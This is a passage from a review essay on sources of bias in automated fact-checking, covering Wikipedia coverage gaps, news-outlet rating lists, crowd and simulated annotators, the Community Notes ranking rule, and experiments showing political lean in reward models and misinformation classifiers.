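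The imbalance between languages is greater. Five languages supply 63% of the supporting passages, and the 200 smallest editions together supply under 3%. Even when a page on the right subject existed, the matching software found support for a statement 79% of the time in languages with plenty of text and 36% of the time in those with little. Shen and colleagues attribute most of this gap to matching within the page, for example because editors of smaller editions use fewer links and templates. A checker built on the collection could therefore miss a fact that a human reader would find in the same article.

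Wikipedia's own contribution to the imbalance is harder to measure, because more men than women have held the sort of job that gets a person into an encyclopedia. Simple comparisons of articles can mislead for similar reasons. To address this, Field, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, matched similar articles from a set of 444,045 English articles about living people. For each article about a woman, for example, they looked for the most similar article about a man, using the categories that editors attach to articles. A shared rare category such as "American short story writers" counted for more than a common one such as "Living people", and they discarded poor matches.

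Before matching, articles about African American, Asian American and Hispanic people were longer on average than articles about other Americans. After matching, articles about African American and Hispanic people were about as long as their matches, while those about Asian Americans were shorter, averaging 792 words compared with 854. Articles about women (excluding transgender women, whom the researchers studied separately) averaged 669 words, compared with 792 for the matching articles about men. The articles about women also had fewer edits and existed in fewer languages.

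Earlier studies had found that women's biographies were longer than men's. Field and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ, including the matching, the exclusion of very short articles and changes to Wikipedia itself. They don't claim that editors' prejudice caused the gaps, since editors rely on newspapers and books that may have covered women less. But some gaps seem to arise within particular editions. Among pairs where both articles existed in Spanish, the Spanish articles about African Americans were a fifth shorter than their matches, while the English articles for the same pairs didn't differ significantly in length.

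A shorter article probably gives a checker fewer facts to compare a claim with. A missing article is worse, and *WikiOriginQA* (Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often articles are missing. The researchers wanted to find facts that belong to a particular culture without asking experts to pick them. They assumed that people write about a local subject first in the local language, so the earliest article shows where knowledge of it began. For example, the Japanese article on Kusatsu Onsen, a hot spring, should be older than the article in any other language. They compared creation dates across 342 languages and had a language model write questions from the oldest articles.

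The method works fairly well. A manual check found that 96 of the 108 Japanese questions (89%) were about something from Japan. In other languages, the software wrongly assigned Luxembourg to Pashto, because a link in Wikidata was missing, and a protein to Ukrainian. The method does not suit languages like Spanish that many countries share. It also misses local subjects first described in English, which is common for languages with a small Wikipedia.

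English Wikipedia had articles on 18% of the subjects behind the Japanese questions, 7% of those behind the Ukrainian questions, and 31% for Slovak, the highest share among the eight languages. The samples are small, between 26 and 108 subjects per language, and many of the subjects are obscure, such as a painter who taught art in Osaka in 1879. Still, a checker that consults only English Wikipedia would have no article on most of them.

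Haneda and colleagues then asked several language models the questions, and the models tended to do better on subjects with an English article. That could be because the models learned from the English text, or because those subjects are better known and the questions about them are easier.

The scoring software marked 79 of GPT-5's 108 answers to the Japanese questions wrong, but people who reread them found that 14 were right. Most of the 14 differed from the reference answer only in spelling, often in how they wrote a Japanese name in Roman letters. Counting all 14 as right raises GPT-5's score from 27% to 40%. English names rarely have this problem, so part of any gap between English and Japanese scores may come from the answer key.

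### Ratings of news outlets

Many systems use a list of ratings to decide which websites count as evidence. A popular list is Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates 9,365 outlets and other organisations for political bias, factual reporting and credibility. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) found it in 372 of the 10,642 papers they sampled. Of the 32 most cited papers that used it, 8 were about developing ways to detect misinformation, so its ratings may already be part of the training data for automated checkers.

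According to the site, one man, Dave Van Zandt, owns it and makes all final decisions, and its method is "not a tested scientific method". Researchers often call it an independent fact-checking organisation nonetheless. It published detailed scoring rules only in 2025, after most of the papers had appeared, and Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues doubt that it follows them. Economic outlook makes up 35% of the bias score, and state ownership counts as left-wing. By that rule, Saudi government propaganda should lean left, since a state company dominates the economy. But the site rates *Arab News*, which it considers Saudi propaganda, as right of centre and does not mention economics in its explanation.

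Their most important objection for fact-checking is that the bias and factuality scores overlap. The factuality score runs from 0 (best) to 10. Failed fact-checks make up 40% of it, sourcing 25%, transparency 25%, and one-sidedness or omission 10%. An outlet can therefore get a worse factuality score for taking sides, even if everything it publishes is true.

The effect is small by itself. A completely one-sided outlet with no other faults would score 1.0, and its rating would drop only from "very high" to "high". The overlap matters more in the credibility rating, which adds points for factuality to points for political balance and web traffic, then subtracts points for outlets in countries with little press freedom. The site puts South Sudan in its "limited freedom" group, which costs an outlet one point. Take two invented outlets whose reporting is equally good:

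| | Small outlet in South Sudan | Large outlet in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| "High" factual reporting | 3 | 3 |
| "Least biased" | 3 | 3 |
| Web traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Press freedom | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |
| Credibility | Medium | High |

The South Sudanese outlet gets a lower grade because of its government and small readership, even though the rater already knows that its reporting is good. Censorship would be a fair reason for caution if the outlet were unknown. A checker that accepts only "high credibility" sources would reject the local report and keep the foreign one.

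The best defence of such lists is that they largely agree. Lin and co-authors (2023), as reported by Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues, found that Media Bias/Fact Check corresponds closely to other lists such as NewsGuard and Ad Fontes. This agreement would be unlikely if its ratings were just one man's arbitrary judgments. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues answer that the lists agree because they all reflect the same conventional opinions about the press, which they trace to a long conservative campaign against "liberal media".

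Uscinski made the same objection about fact-checkers who agree, but the historical account doesn't establish that the ratings are wrong. Republican laypeople in the Twitter study also rated the sites that Trump's supporters shared as less trustworthy, which is some independent evidence for the ratings on American politics. No such check exists for a small newspaper in Juba. Ad Fontes has a conservative, a liberal and a centrist rate each source, but that balance helps little if none of them knows the country.

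A fair number of misjudged outlets is acceptable in a study that averages over thousands of American links, but not when a checker needs one particular local report.

### From a gap to a wrong verdict

An uneven reference does not necessarily produce unequal verdicts. A checker needs one good document for each claim, so having thousands of documents about Ohio does not affect how it judges a claim about South Sudan. South Sudan's 2018 peace agreement is public and in English, so a system that finds it could judge the post about power-sharing correctly, even if few fact-checkers work in Juba. Women's shorter biographies may not matter either, if most checked claims are about politicians with long articles.

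Even a perfectly balanced collection will not help if the search step ranks the local document 31st and the system reads only the top 30, or if the model relies on what it learned in training instead of the retrieved text.

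## Studies of the people who label claims

Two people can read the same document and label a claim differently, possibly because of their politics, background or habits. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments with crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Researchers can ask them about their politics and compare their labels with those of professional fact-checkers.

### What annotators bring to a claim

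*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) collects several of these experiments. In one, Roitero and colleagues had about 600 American workers judge 180 statements by politicians, 120 from PolitiFact and 60 from Australia's RMIT ABC Fact Check. Ten workers judged each statement on a three-level scale, ten others on a six-level scale, and ten more on a scale from 0 to 100. The workers saw the statement, the speaker's name and the year. They had to look for evidence with a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own sites, and give a link for every judgement.

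The workers hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, was between 0.07 and 0.13 on every scale they used. On the 0-to-100 scale, 35% of the scores were multiples of ten. Between 17% and 23% of the links went to Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's gaps can carry over into crowd labels even if the finished checker never uses the site.

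The researchers gave each worker a standardised score for how well they separated true statements from false ones, relative to the other workers. Liberals averaged 0.25 and conservatives −0.21, but scores within each group had a standard deviation of at least 1.3, so a worker's politics is a poor guide to their skill. Scores did not differ significantly by party identification, but they did by opinion of a wall on the Mexican border, with opponents averaging 0.17 and supporters −0.38. Older workers and those who did well on a test of analytic thinking were also slightly better.

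These scores treat the fact-checkers' labels as correct, so a liberal slant at PolitiFact would also make liberals look more discerning. The Australian statements, in which few Americans have a stake, don't settle this. The gap between supporters and opponents of the wall was significant for PolitiFact's statements, and Soprano reports no such gap for the Australian ones alone. That could be because PolitiFact's labels lean left, or because some workers judge worse when their own politics is involved. Each worker also judged only three Australian statements, so a real gap could easily have gone unnoticed.

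Draws and colleagues examined the causes more closely. Data from an earlier experiment suggested that Republicans and very conservative workers overrated the truth of statements the most, especially statements from their own side. They preregistered seven hypotheses and tested them with 302 new workers and the same 180 statements. They converted all labels to −1 for false, 0 for in between and 1 for true, so a worker who calls a false statement true makes an error of +2.

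| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do workers overrate truth in general? | Yes, by 0.33 on average |
| Do they overrate speakers they like? | Yes (correlation 0.25) |
| Do more confident workers make larger errors? | Yes, slightly |
| Do workers with a stronger belief in science make smaller errors? | No, slightly larger ones |
| Does trust in politics increase errors? | No significant effect |
| Does analytic thinking reduce errors? | No significant effect |
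| Do workers favour statements from their own party? | No significant effect |

The favouritism towards one's own party in the earlier data did not reappear. Liking the speaker mattered, but the workers rated the speaker and the statement in the same task, so some may have liked a politician more because the statement seemed true. The result about belief in science is shaky because it appears only after adjusting for the workers' other traits.

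The workers' errors on Australian politics are more surprising. They overrated statements from the Labor Party by 0.51 on average, but statements from its centre-right rival, the Liberal Party, by only 0.08. Soprano says that workers underestimated the Liberal statements, but this is true only relative to the others. The researchers had picked equal numbers of true, false and in-between statements from each party, so different base rates can't explain the gap. Party loyalty is also unlikely to explain it, because the workers were all in the United States.

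With only about 30 statements per party, a few convincing falsehoods from Labor politicians could have produced the gap. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of hiring outsiders to get neutral labels. People who know nothing about a country's politics have to judge statements by how plausible they sound, and their errors can be mostly about one party's statements. A developer who had workers in Ohio label claims about South Sudan would run the same risk.

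The labels also come only from workers who finished the task and passed its quality checks. Of the 2,742 who started, 75% gave up and 14% failed the checks, leaving 11%.

### What pooling many judgements does

Labels can still be useful when workers disagree, because errors that vary from worker to worker tend to cancel out in an average. When Roitero and colleagues averaged the ten scores for each statement, the averages were mostly higher for statements that the fact-checkers had rated as more truthful. The crowd could not tell PolitiFact's "false" from its "pants on fire", but the averages for true and false statements were clearly different once the researchers merged PolitiFact's six labels into two.

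Averaging workers' labels does not remove the errors they share. The workers in the experiment by Draws and colleagues overrated the truth of claims by 0.33, and averaging the ratings of ten thousand similar people would give about the same error. Averaging also discards the disagreement among workers, which some developers keep and use in training.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tried to cancel out political errors by balancing the crowd. They recruited 1,128 Americans and gave each of them 20 articles from a set of 207. The set came from a larger pool that Facebook's software had selected, largely as possible misinformation. The laypeople saw only the headline and opening lines, though half also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

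The fact-checkers agreed only moderately with one another. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 overall and 0.56 for political articles, and all three chose the same verdict for just under half of the articles. When laypeople saw the publisher's name, the average rating of a balanced crowd of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, rising to 0.66 for a crowd of 22. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small balanced crowd can match fact-checkers.

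The comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it should, because the average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them and so is easier to agree with. A fourth fact-checker who had a correlation of 0.62 with each of the three would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. Allen and colleagues also had four professional journalists check the same articles, and the journalists' average had a correlation of 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. The crowd's 0.66 is still impressive for people who read a few lines and spent 36 seconds on each article.

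Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even about articles that had nothing to do with politics. A crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced crowd of the same size, but Democrats needed only about half as many people as a balanced crowd to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. Balancing a crowd therefore requires more ratings but loses little accuracy, and it addresses the complaint that liberals wrote the labels.

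A politically balanced crowd does not label every claim equally well. The crowd's true-or-not-true verdicts were right 83% of the time for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, but 74% of the time for the rest. Balance is easier to achieve in the United States, where the two parties are about the same size. Allen and colleagues warn that elsewhere a majority could certify falsehoods at the expense of a minority. A random crowd of 26 will contain, on average, less than one member of a group that makes up 3% of the population.

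### How Community Notes ranks notes

The researchers in that experiment decided who rated what, but volunteers on X's Community Notes choose which posts to write notes on and which notes to rate. The system began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Allen, Martel and Rand, which found that contributors tended to rate content from the other political side rather than their own.

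Under a simple vote, a note's fate would then depend on which side turned up. Birdwatch did use a vote at first, with a bar of 84% "helpful" ratings, and outside researchers pointed out that an organised group could abuse it. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced it with a method that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, with this equation:

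predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is apart from viewpoint. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f_u and f_n. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The software estimates the viewpoints by finding the numbers that best predict the ratings, without anyone entering the raters' politics.

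In the 2022 version, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The software leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. It fits the equation to the remaining ratings.
3. It gives each note a provisional label based on i_n alone. A note is "helpful" at 0.40 or above, "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" in between.
4. It removes raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who wrote too many poor notes. This step cuts about half of the raters and ratings.
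5. It fits the equation again and assigns the final labels. The public sees only the notes labelled "helpful".

In an example with three invented notes, μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and each rater belongs to either a left camp with viewpoint −1 or a right camp with viewpoint +1.

| | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left camp | 16 of 16 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
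| "Helpful" ratings from the right camp | 0 of 4 | 8 of 10 | no ratings |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Note's own term, i_n | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Shown to the public? | No | Yes | No |

A and B would tie in a simple vote. For A, the equation has to produce 1 for the left camp and 0 for the right:

- Left: 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1
- Right: 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0

The solution for A is i_n = 0.2 and f_n = −0.5, so the software attributes most of A's success to its left-wing viewpoint. Both camps like B equally, so B's f_n is 0 and its i_n is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

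For C there is only the left camp's equation, and many pairs of numbers satisfy it. The method chooses between them by penalising large numbers. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of i_n plus 0.03 times the square of f_n, so the software prefers to explain praise by viewpoint. The cheapest solution is i_n = 0.12 and f_n = −0.58. More praise from the left camp won't get C published until some people in the right camp rate it helpful as well. (The penalties also pull the numbers for A and B slightly towards zero, but the outcomes stay the same.)

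Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. Democrats found the notes it chose about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the baselines, which included the old vote, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. The notes still appealed more to Democrats, nearly 80% of whom called them helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans. People who saw a note were 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

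### What the ranking rule cannot fix

A note can get a high score and still be wrong, because the score measures whether people with different viewpoints approve of it. If nine out of ten raters in each camp believe the same myth, a note that repeats it gets a score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and X displays it.

Small groups have a related problem, because their objections can be outvoted in both camps. Suppose each camp has 20 raters, one of whom belongs to an immigrant community that the note misdescribes. If everyone else rates the note helpful, it scores 0.65. The equation has only one viewpoint scale, which doesn't separate the two dissenters from the rest of their camps. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second scale, but it reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they left it out. They expected to add more scales as the number of contributors grew, but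 a scale that separates a tiny group from everyone else will hardly ever improve the average prediction. Step 4 can make the problem worse, because people who often disagree with both camps may fall below the 66% mark and lose their influence on all notes.

The rule also gives each camp something close to a veto. Note B would disappear if approval in the right camp fell from 80% to below 60%, even if nothing changed on the left. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug use, which reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this. That channel and one other made at least twenty other such appeals.

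Most proposed notes never appear, and only 9% of those in the data of Renault and colleagues became "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues deliberately set a high bar because they considered publishing a poor note worse than holding back a good one. An accurate correction may remain hidden if it contradicts what one camp firmly believes, so the absence of a note is weak evidence that a post is true. A developer who labelled posts without notes as "true" would copy the raters' blind spots.

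### Why Republicans' posts get more notes

Community Notes lets researchers compare the parties without relying on professional fact-checkers, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Renault and colleagues analysed 218,382 notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts the person was connected to and, where necessary, had a language model read the person's posts.

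| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that became "helpful" | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Number of "helpful" notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The ratio falls to 2.1 or 1.7 if only one of the two methods based on connections is used to identify Republicans. The gap was widest for health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts, and narrowest for the economy, where they wrote 64%.

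A random sample of 474,394 posts contained more by Democrats than by Republicans, so the gap between the parties probably isn't due to Republicans posting more. The gap was also wider among helpful notes than among proposed notes. If it arose because most Community Notes contributors are Democrats who target Republicans, the ranking rule should have rejected many of their notes and narrowed the gap.

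This is strong evidence against the theory that liberal fact-checkers create the difference, because they have no special role in Community Notes. It is weaker evidence about how much misinformation each party posts. People write notes on posts they have seen, and a random sample of posts doesn't account for how many people saw each one. If Republicans' misleading posts reached more readers, they would attract more notes even if Democrats posted just as many.

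The two camps may also differ in how willing they are to correct their own side. If right-leaning raters approved half of the accurate notes on Republicans' posts, while left-leaning raters rejected every note on Democrats' posts, only Republicans would receive notes, even with equal numbers of false posts from each party. A milder difference would still inflate the ratio, and it can't be detected from the counts of helpful notes. Joe Biden's posts received 1,011 proposed notes, of which 13 were rated helpful. Most of the others may have been partisan complaints, but some may have been accurate notes that Democrats didn't like.

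The press release by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, gives examples of Community Notes that correct simple errors. One corrects a post whose picture of a flooded "New York" came from Jakarta in 2015. If most successful notes are like this, the two-to-one ratio may not apply to claims that are harder to settle. That would not change the researchers' practical conclusion that a platform that replaces its fact-checkers with Community Notes should still expect to flag Republicans more often.

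### Simulated annotators

Recruiting a balanced crowd takes time and money, so some researchers have used language models to simulate one. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment by La Barbera and colleagues in which 200 people had judged 122 political and social statements. They used 70 of the statements, all from 2022, and 50 simulated annotators, ten of whom rated each statement. Each annotator's profile was based on a real participant and included age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, party, and opinions on the border wall and climate policy. For each statement, the annotator chose one web page from a list, received a summary of the page, and rated the statement on PolitiFact's six-level scale.

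The researchers ran the experiment with three small language models. This is how often individual ratings matched the fact-checkers' label exactly:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Mistral | 44% | 42% | 44% |

The real Democrats and Republicans were ten percentage points apart, while the simulated ones were never more than about two points apart. The contrast is weaker when the six levels are merged into true and false. The gap between the real groups then shrinks to five points, and Llama's simulated Republicans score about five points higher than its simulated Democrats.

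The uniformity of the simulated annotators shows that their profiles had little effect. Their agreement with one another on the six-level scale was at least 0.87 by Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.26 for the people. Balancing such a crowd by party would therefore add little variety to its judgments. Costabile and colleagues regard the uniformity mainly as an advantage and call the simulated annotators "bias-free", but annotators who all had the same slant would also show no differences between groups.

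Pooling the ratings of Gemma 2's simulated annotators gained very little because they mostly made the same errors, which could not cancel out. On the true-or-false scale, individual people were right about 72% of the time, and their pooled verdicts were right for 62 of the 70 statements, or 89%. The simulated annotators were right 88% of the time individually, and their pooled verdicts were also right for 62 statements.

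Llama beat the human crowd, with 67 of 70 pooled verdicts right, but the statements were from 2022 and its training text may have included the fact-checkers' verdicts. The instructions, which combined a detailed background for each simulated annotator with a request to contribute "thoughtfully and objectively", could also explain some of the uniformity. That request may have suppressed the differences that the backgrounds were supposed to create.

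## Experiments that change the training data

A slant in labels or documents affects a checker only if the checker learns it. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on different text and comparing what the copies do. Inspecting the data can't show what a checker learned, and two finished models usually differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their training data. Only a few teams have run such experiments on tasks close to fact-checking.

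### How a reward model learns from pairs

The best-known experiment of this kind uses reward models, which learn their scores from pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula. If the model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, then

chance that A is the better answer = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose the request is for a true statement, A is "orangutans are great apes", and B is the false claim that Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun. An untrained model might score A at 0.2 and B at 1.2, which gives A a 27% chance of being better. The training software compares this chance with the label, which marks A as better, and adjusts the model to raise A's score relative to B's. If A's score becomes 1.2 and B's becomes 0.2, A's chance rises to 73%. The chance depends only on the difference between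 the scores, so adding five points to both would not change it.

The software repeats this for thousands of pairs. Like a classifier trained on labelled claims, the model can learn any feature that separates the better answers from the worse ones, such as their length. The trained model will score any text, including opinions that are neither true nor false.

### Truthfulness training and political opinions

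Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements and then had them score political opinions. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times in front of a mirror.
- FEVER has statements about people and things, based on Wikipedia.
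- SciQ has science questions.
- The fourth dataset has 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini generated. The researchers read several hundred of them and judged 90 to 95% to be objectively true or false.

To keep politics out of the training data, the researchers searched the datasets for political keywords, read the matches, and removed those that were political. The removed examples made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets, and included 35 SciQ examples about climate change. GPT-3.5 then checked 1,000 examples from each dataset and also found very little political content.

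The researchers started from three Pythia language models, whose training text is public, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size on each of four datasets, repeating each of the twelve combinations five times with different splits of the data. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of opinions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. For example, one pair contrasts the left-leaning view that the law should require paid family leave with the right-leaning view that employers should decide.

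The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations. The gap usually grew with model size. But Fulay and colleagues trained all the parameters of the smallest model and only a small set of added parameters in the two larger ones, so the training method differed along with size.

The three existing reward models tested, which other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, also favoured the left-leaning statements. The larger models again did so more strongly, though the models also differed in their training data.

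The lean varied a lot by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall gap between right-leaning and left-leaning statements and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives these gaps, where a plus sign means that right-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Trained on truthfulness | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
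| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

Reward scores have no fixed unit, so the sizes of the numbers in the two columns can't be compared. Both kinds of model gave higher scores to the right-leaning statements on taxation, but only the truthfulness models did so on the death penalty.

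### What could explain the lean

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) comes close to concluding that truth leans left. He argues that a model trained to be honest has to contradict positions that reject expert consensus, such as denying climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and that such positions are more common on the far right. He cites the result of Fulay and colleagues in support.

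Hagendorff's premise may well be right for those claims, but the experiment is poor evidence for his conclusion. Most of the sample statements that Fulay and colleagues print are about what governments should do, and no fact settles whether employers should decide on family leave. The differences between topics don't fit his conclusion well either. If accuracy explained the lean, climate change should have one of the largest gaps, because the science is clearest there. It does in the models trained on human preferences, but in the truthfulness models its gap is less than a third of the gap on labor unions, and the lean reverses on the death penalty.

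The lean could also come from the Pile, the collection of text that Pythia learned from before it was trained on truthfulness. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about 175,000 documents from the Pile. Their software classified 4.5% of them as left-leaning and 1.8% as right-leaning. A model might learn from such a collection to associate careful, expert-sounding sentences with left-leaning ones. Training it to prefer careful, expert-sounding sentences could then raise the scores it gives left-leaning ones, even if the training included no political examples.

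The effects of earlier training can survive in a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, built reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based reward models tend to favour words like "freedom" and the Gemma-based ones words like "love". In one training run, this gap narrowed over the first third and then stopped shrinking. In others, it took roughly 100,000 training pairs to remove most of it. Fulay and colleagues' generated facts amount to only 2,000 pairs, so training on them would probably leave most of Pythia's earlier associations in place.

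This explanation seems the most likely, but it has gaps. Christian and colleagues studied broad values such as achievement and friendship, and did not test party politics. Ceron and colleagues found that models' political positions generally match those in their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. For Pythia, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many unusable answers. The version they tested leaned slightly towards restricting migration, while the reward models built on smaller Pythia models scored left-leaning statements about immigration higher.

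The political lean could also come from accidental word patterns in the datasets. Several of the false statements in the printed FEVER examples contain the word "only", as in the claim that an actress "has only ever been an author". A model that learned to associate "only" with false statements would give a lower score to any opinion containing it, such as the right-leaning statement that marriage should only be between a man and a woman.

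Fulay and colleagues tested whether word patterns could explain the lean, using a much simpler program that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the generated facts, this program showed the same lean, so the lean of the models trained on that dataset may be mostly an artefact. On the other three datasets, its lean bore no clear relation to that of the Pythia models. Those datasets account for nine of the twelve combinations, and at least eight of the nine leaned left. Word patterns therefore don't explain most of the result, but a program this simple would miss subtler features such as an even, cautious tone.

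The political statements themselves may have been unevenly matched. When the researchers had another language model classify them, it gave left-leaning statements an average 81% chance of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only a 65% chance of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements make a conservative point in liberal-sounding language. GPT-3.5 may also have written better sentences for one side, and a reward model could detect that difference.

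The biggest weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody trained Pythia on the same pairs with the labels shuffled, or on some preference unrelated to truth, so the lean might appear after almost any training of this kind. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows that this worry is realistic. Terry trained one copy of a language model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers moved a long way from the original model's, but mostly in the same way, and neither copy became clearly liberal or conservative. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more political bias than training for something else.

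Whether a reward model looks "left-leaning" depends on the test. Elle compared seven reward models, including at least one that Fulay and colleagues had tested, with Americans' answers to opinion surveys, and found that the models came closest to the views of Southerners with less formal education. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because choosing between two opposed slogans is a different task from matching the spread of answers in a survey. But a developer who read only one of the papers would get a rather misleading picture.

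### Partisan text and verdicts on news

A reward model that prefers left-leaning opinions will not necessarily mislabel true claims from the right, so researchers need to measure verdicts to find out whether it does. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, measured verdicts with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They continued training four copies, each on a different kind of text: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. The collections were about the same size, and the researchers removed hateful posts.

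The extra text changed the copies' answers to a political questionnaire, usually slightly. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side, on a scale that runs to 10 in each direction.

The researchers then trained all four copies, and the original, to detect misinformation. Everyone got the same 20,690 examples from a dataset based on PolitiFact's labels, and the researchers tested the resulting checkers on 5,911 others. They broke down the accuracy for ten news outlets, five left-leaning (including CNN and *The New York Times*) and five right-leaning (including Fox and Breitbart). The last two columns of this table are simple averages over the five outlets:

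| Extra training text | Overall accuracy | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0% | 87.4% | 91.0% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and miss more of it from left-leaning media, and that right-leaning models do the opposite. The two copies trained on news fit this description, since each was more accurate than the other on the opposing side's outlets. The Reddit copies don't, because the right-leaning one did slightly better on both groups of outlets.

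The samples also look small. If the figures are plain shares of articles labelled correctly, they are consistent with as few as 27 articles for *National Review* and 28 for the *Washington Examiner*, so a single article changes the result by almost four percentage points. On the same assumption, the two news copies differ by 7 correct labels out of about 600 articles from left-leaning outlets and 8 out of about 220 from right-leaning ones. Feng and colleagues give no margins of error for single outlets, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

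Accuracy by outlet also combines misses and false alarms, so higher accuracy for Fox doesn't necessarily mean the checker is stricter with it. The paper does report individual cases that look like a double standard. The two left-leaning copies correctly labelled an item about Donald Trump and record crime as fake, while the two right-leaning copies labelled it true. The results were reversed for an item in which Bernie Sanders complained about water bills in Flint, Michigan.

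The overall scores are stronger evidence. The copies trained on right-leaning text scored about two percentage points lower in each case than those trained on left-leaning text, and three of the four copies did significantly worse than the original RoBERTa. As in the crowd-worker experiments, however, the lower scores may partly reflect disagreement with PolitiFact, which supplied the answers used for scoring.

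### Newer models

No one appears to have published a direct repeat of either experiment on newer models by December 2026. The evidence that truthfulness training shifts models leftward therefore comes from one study of models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the outlet results come from RoBERTa. Several recent experiments test parts of the same chain.

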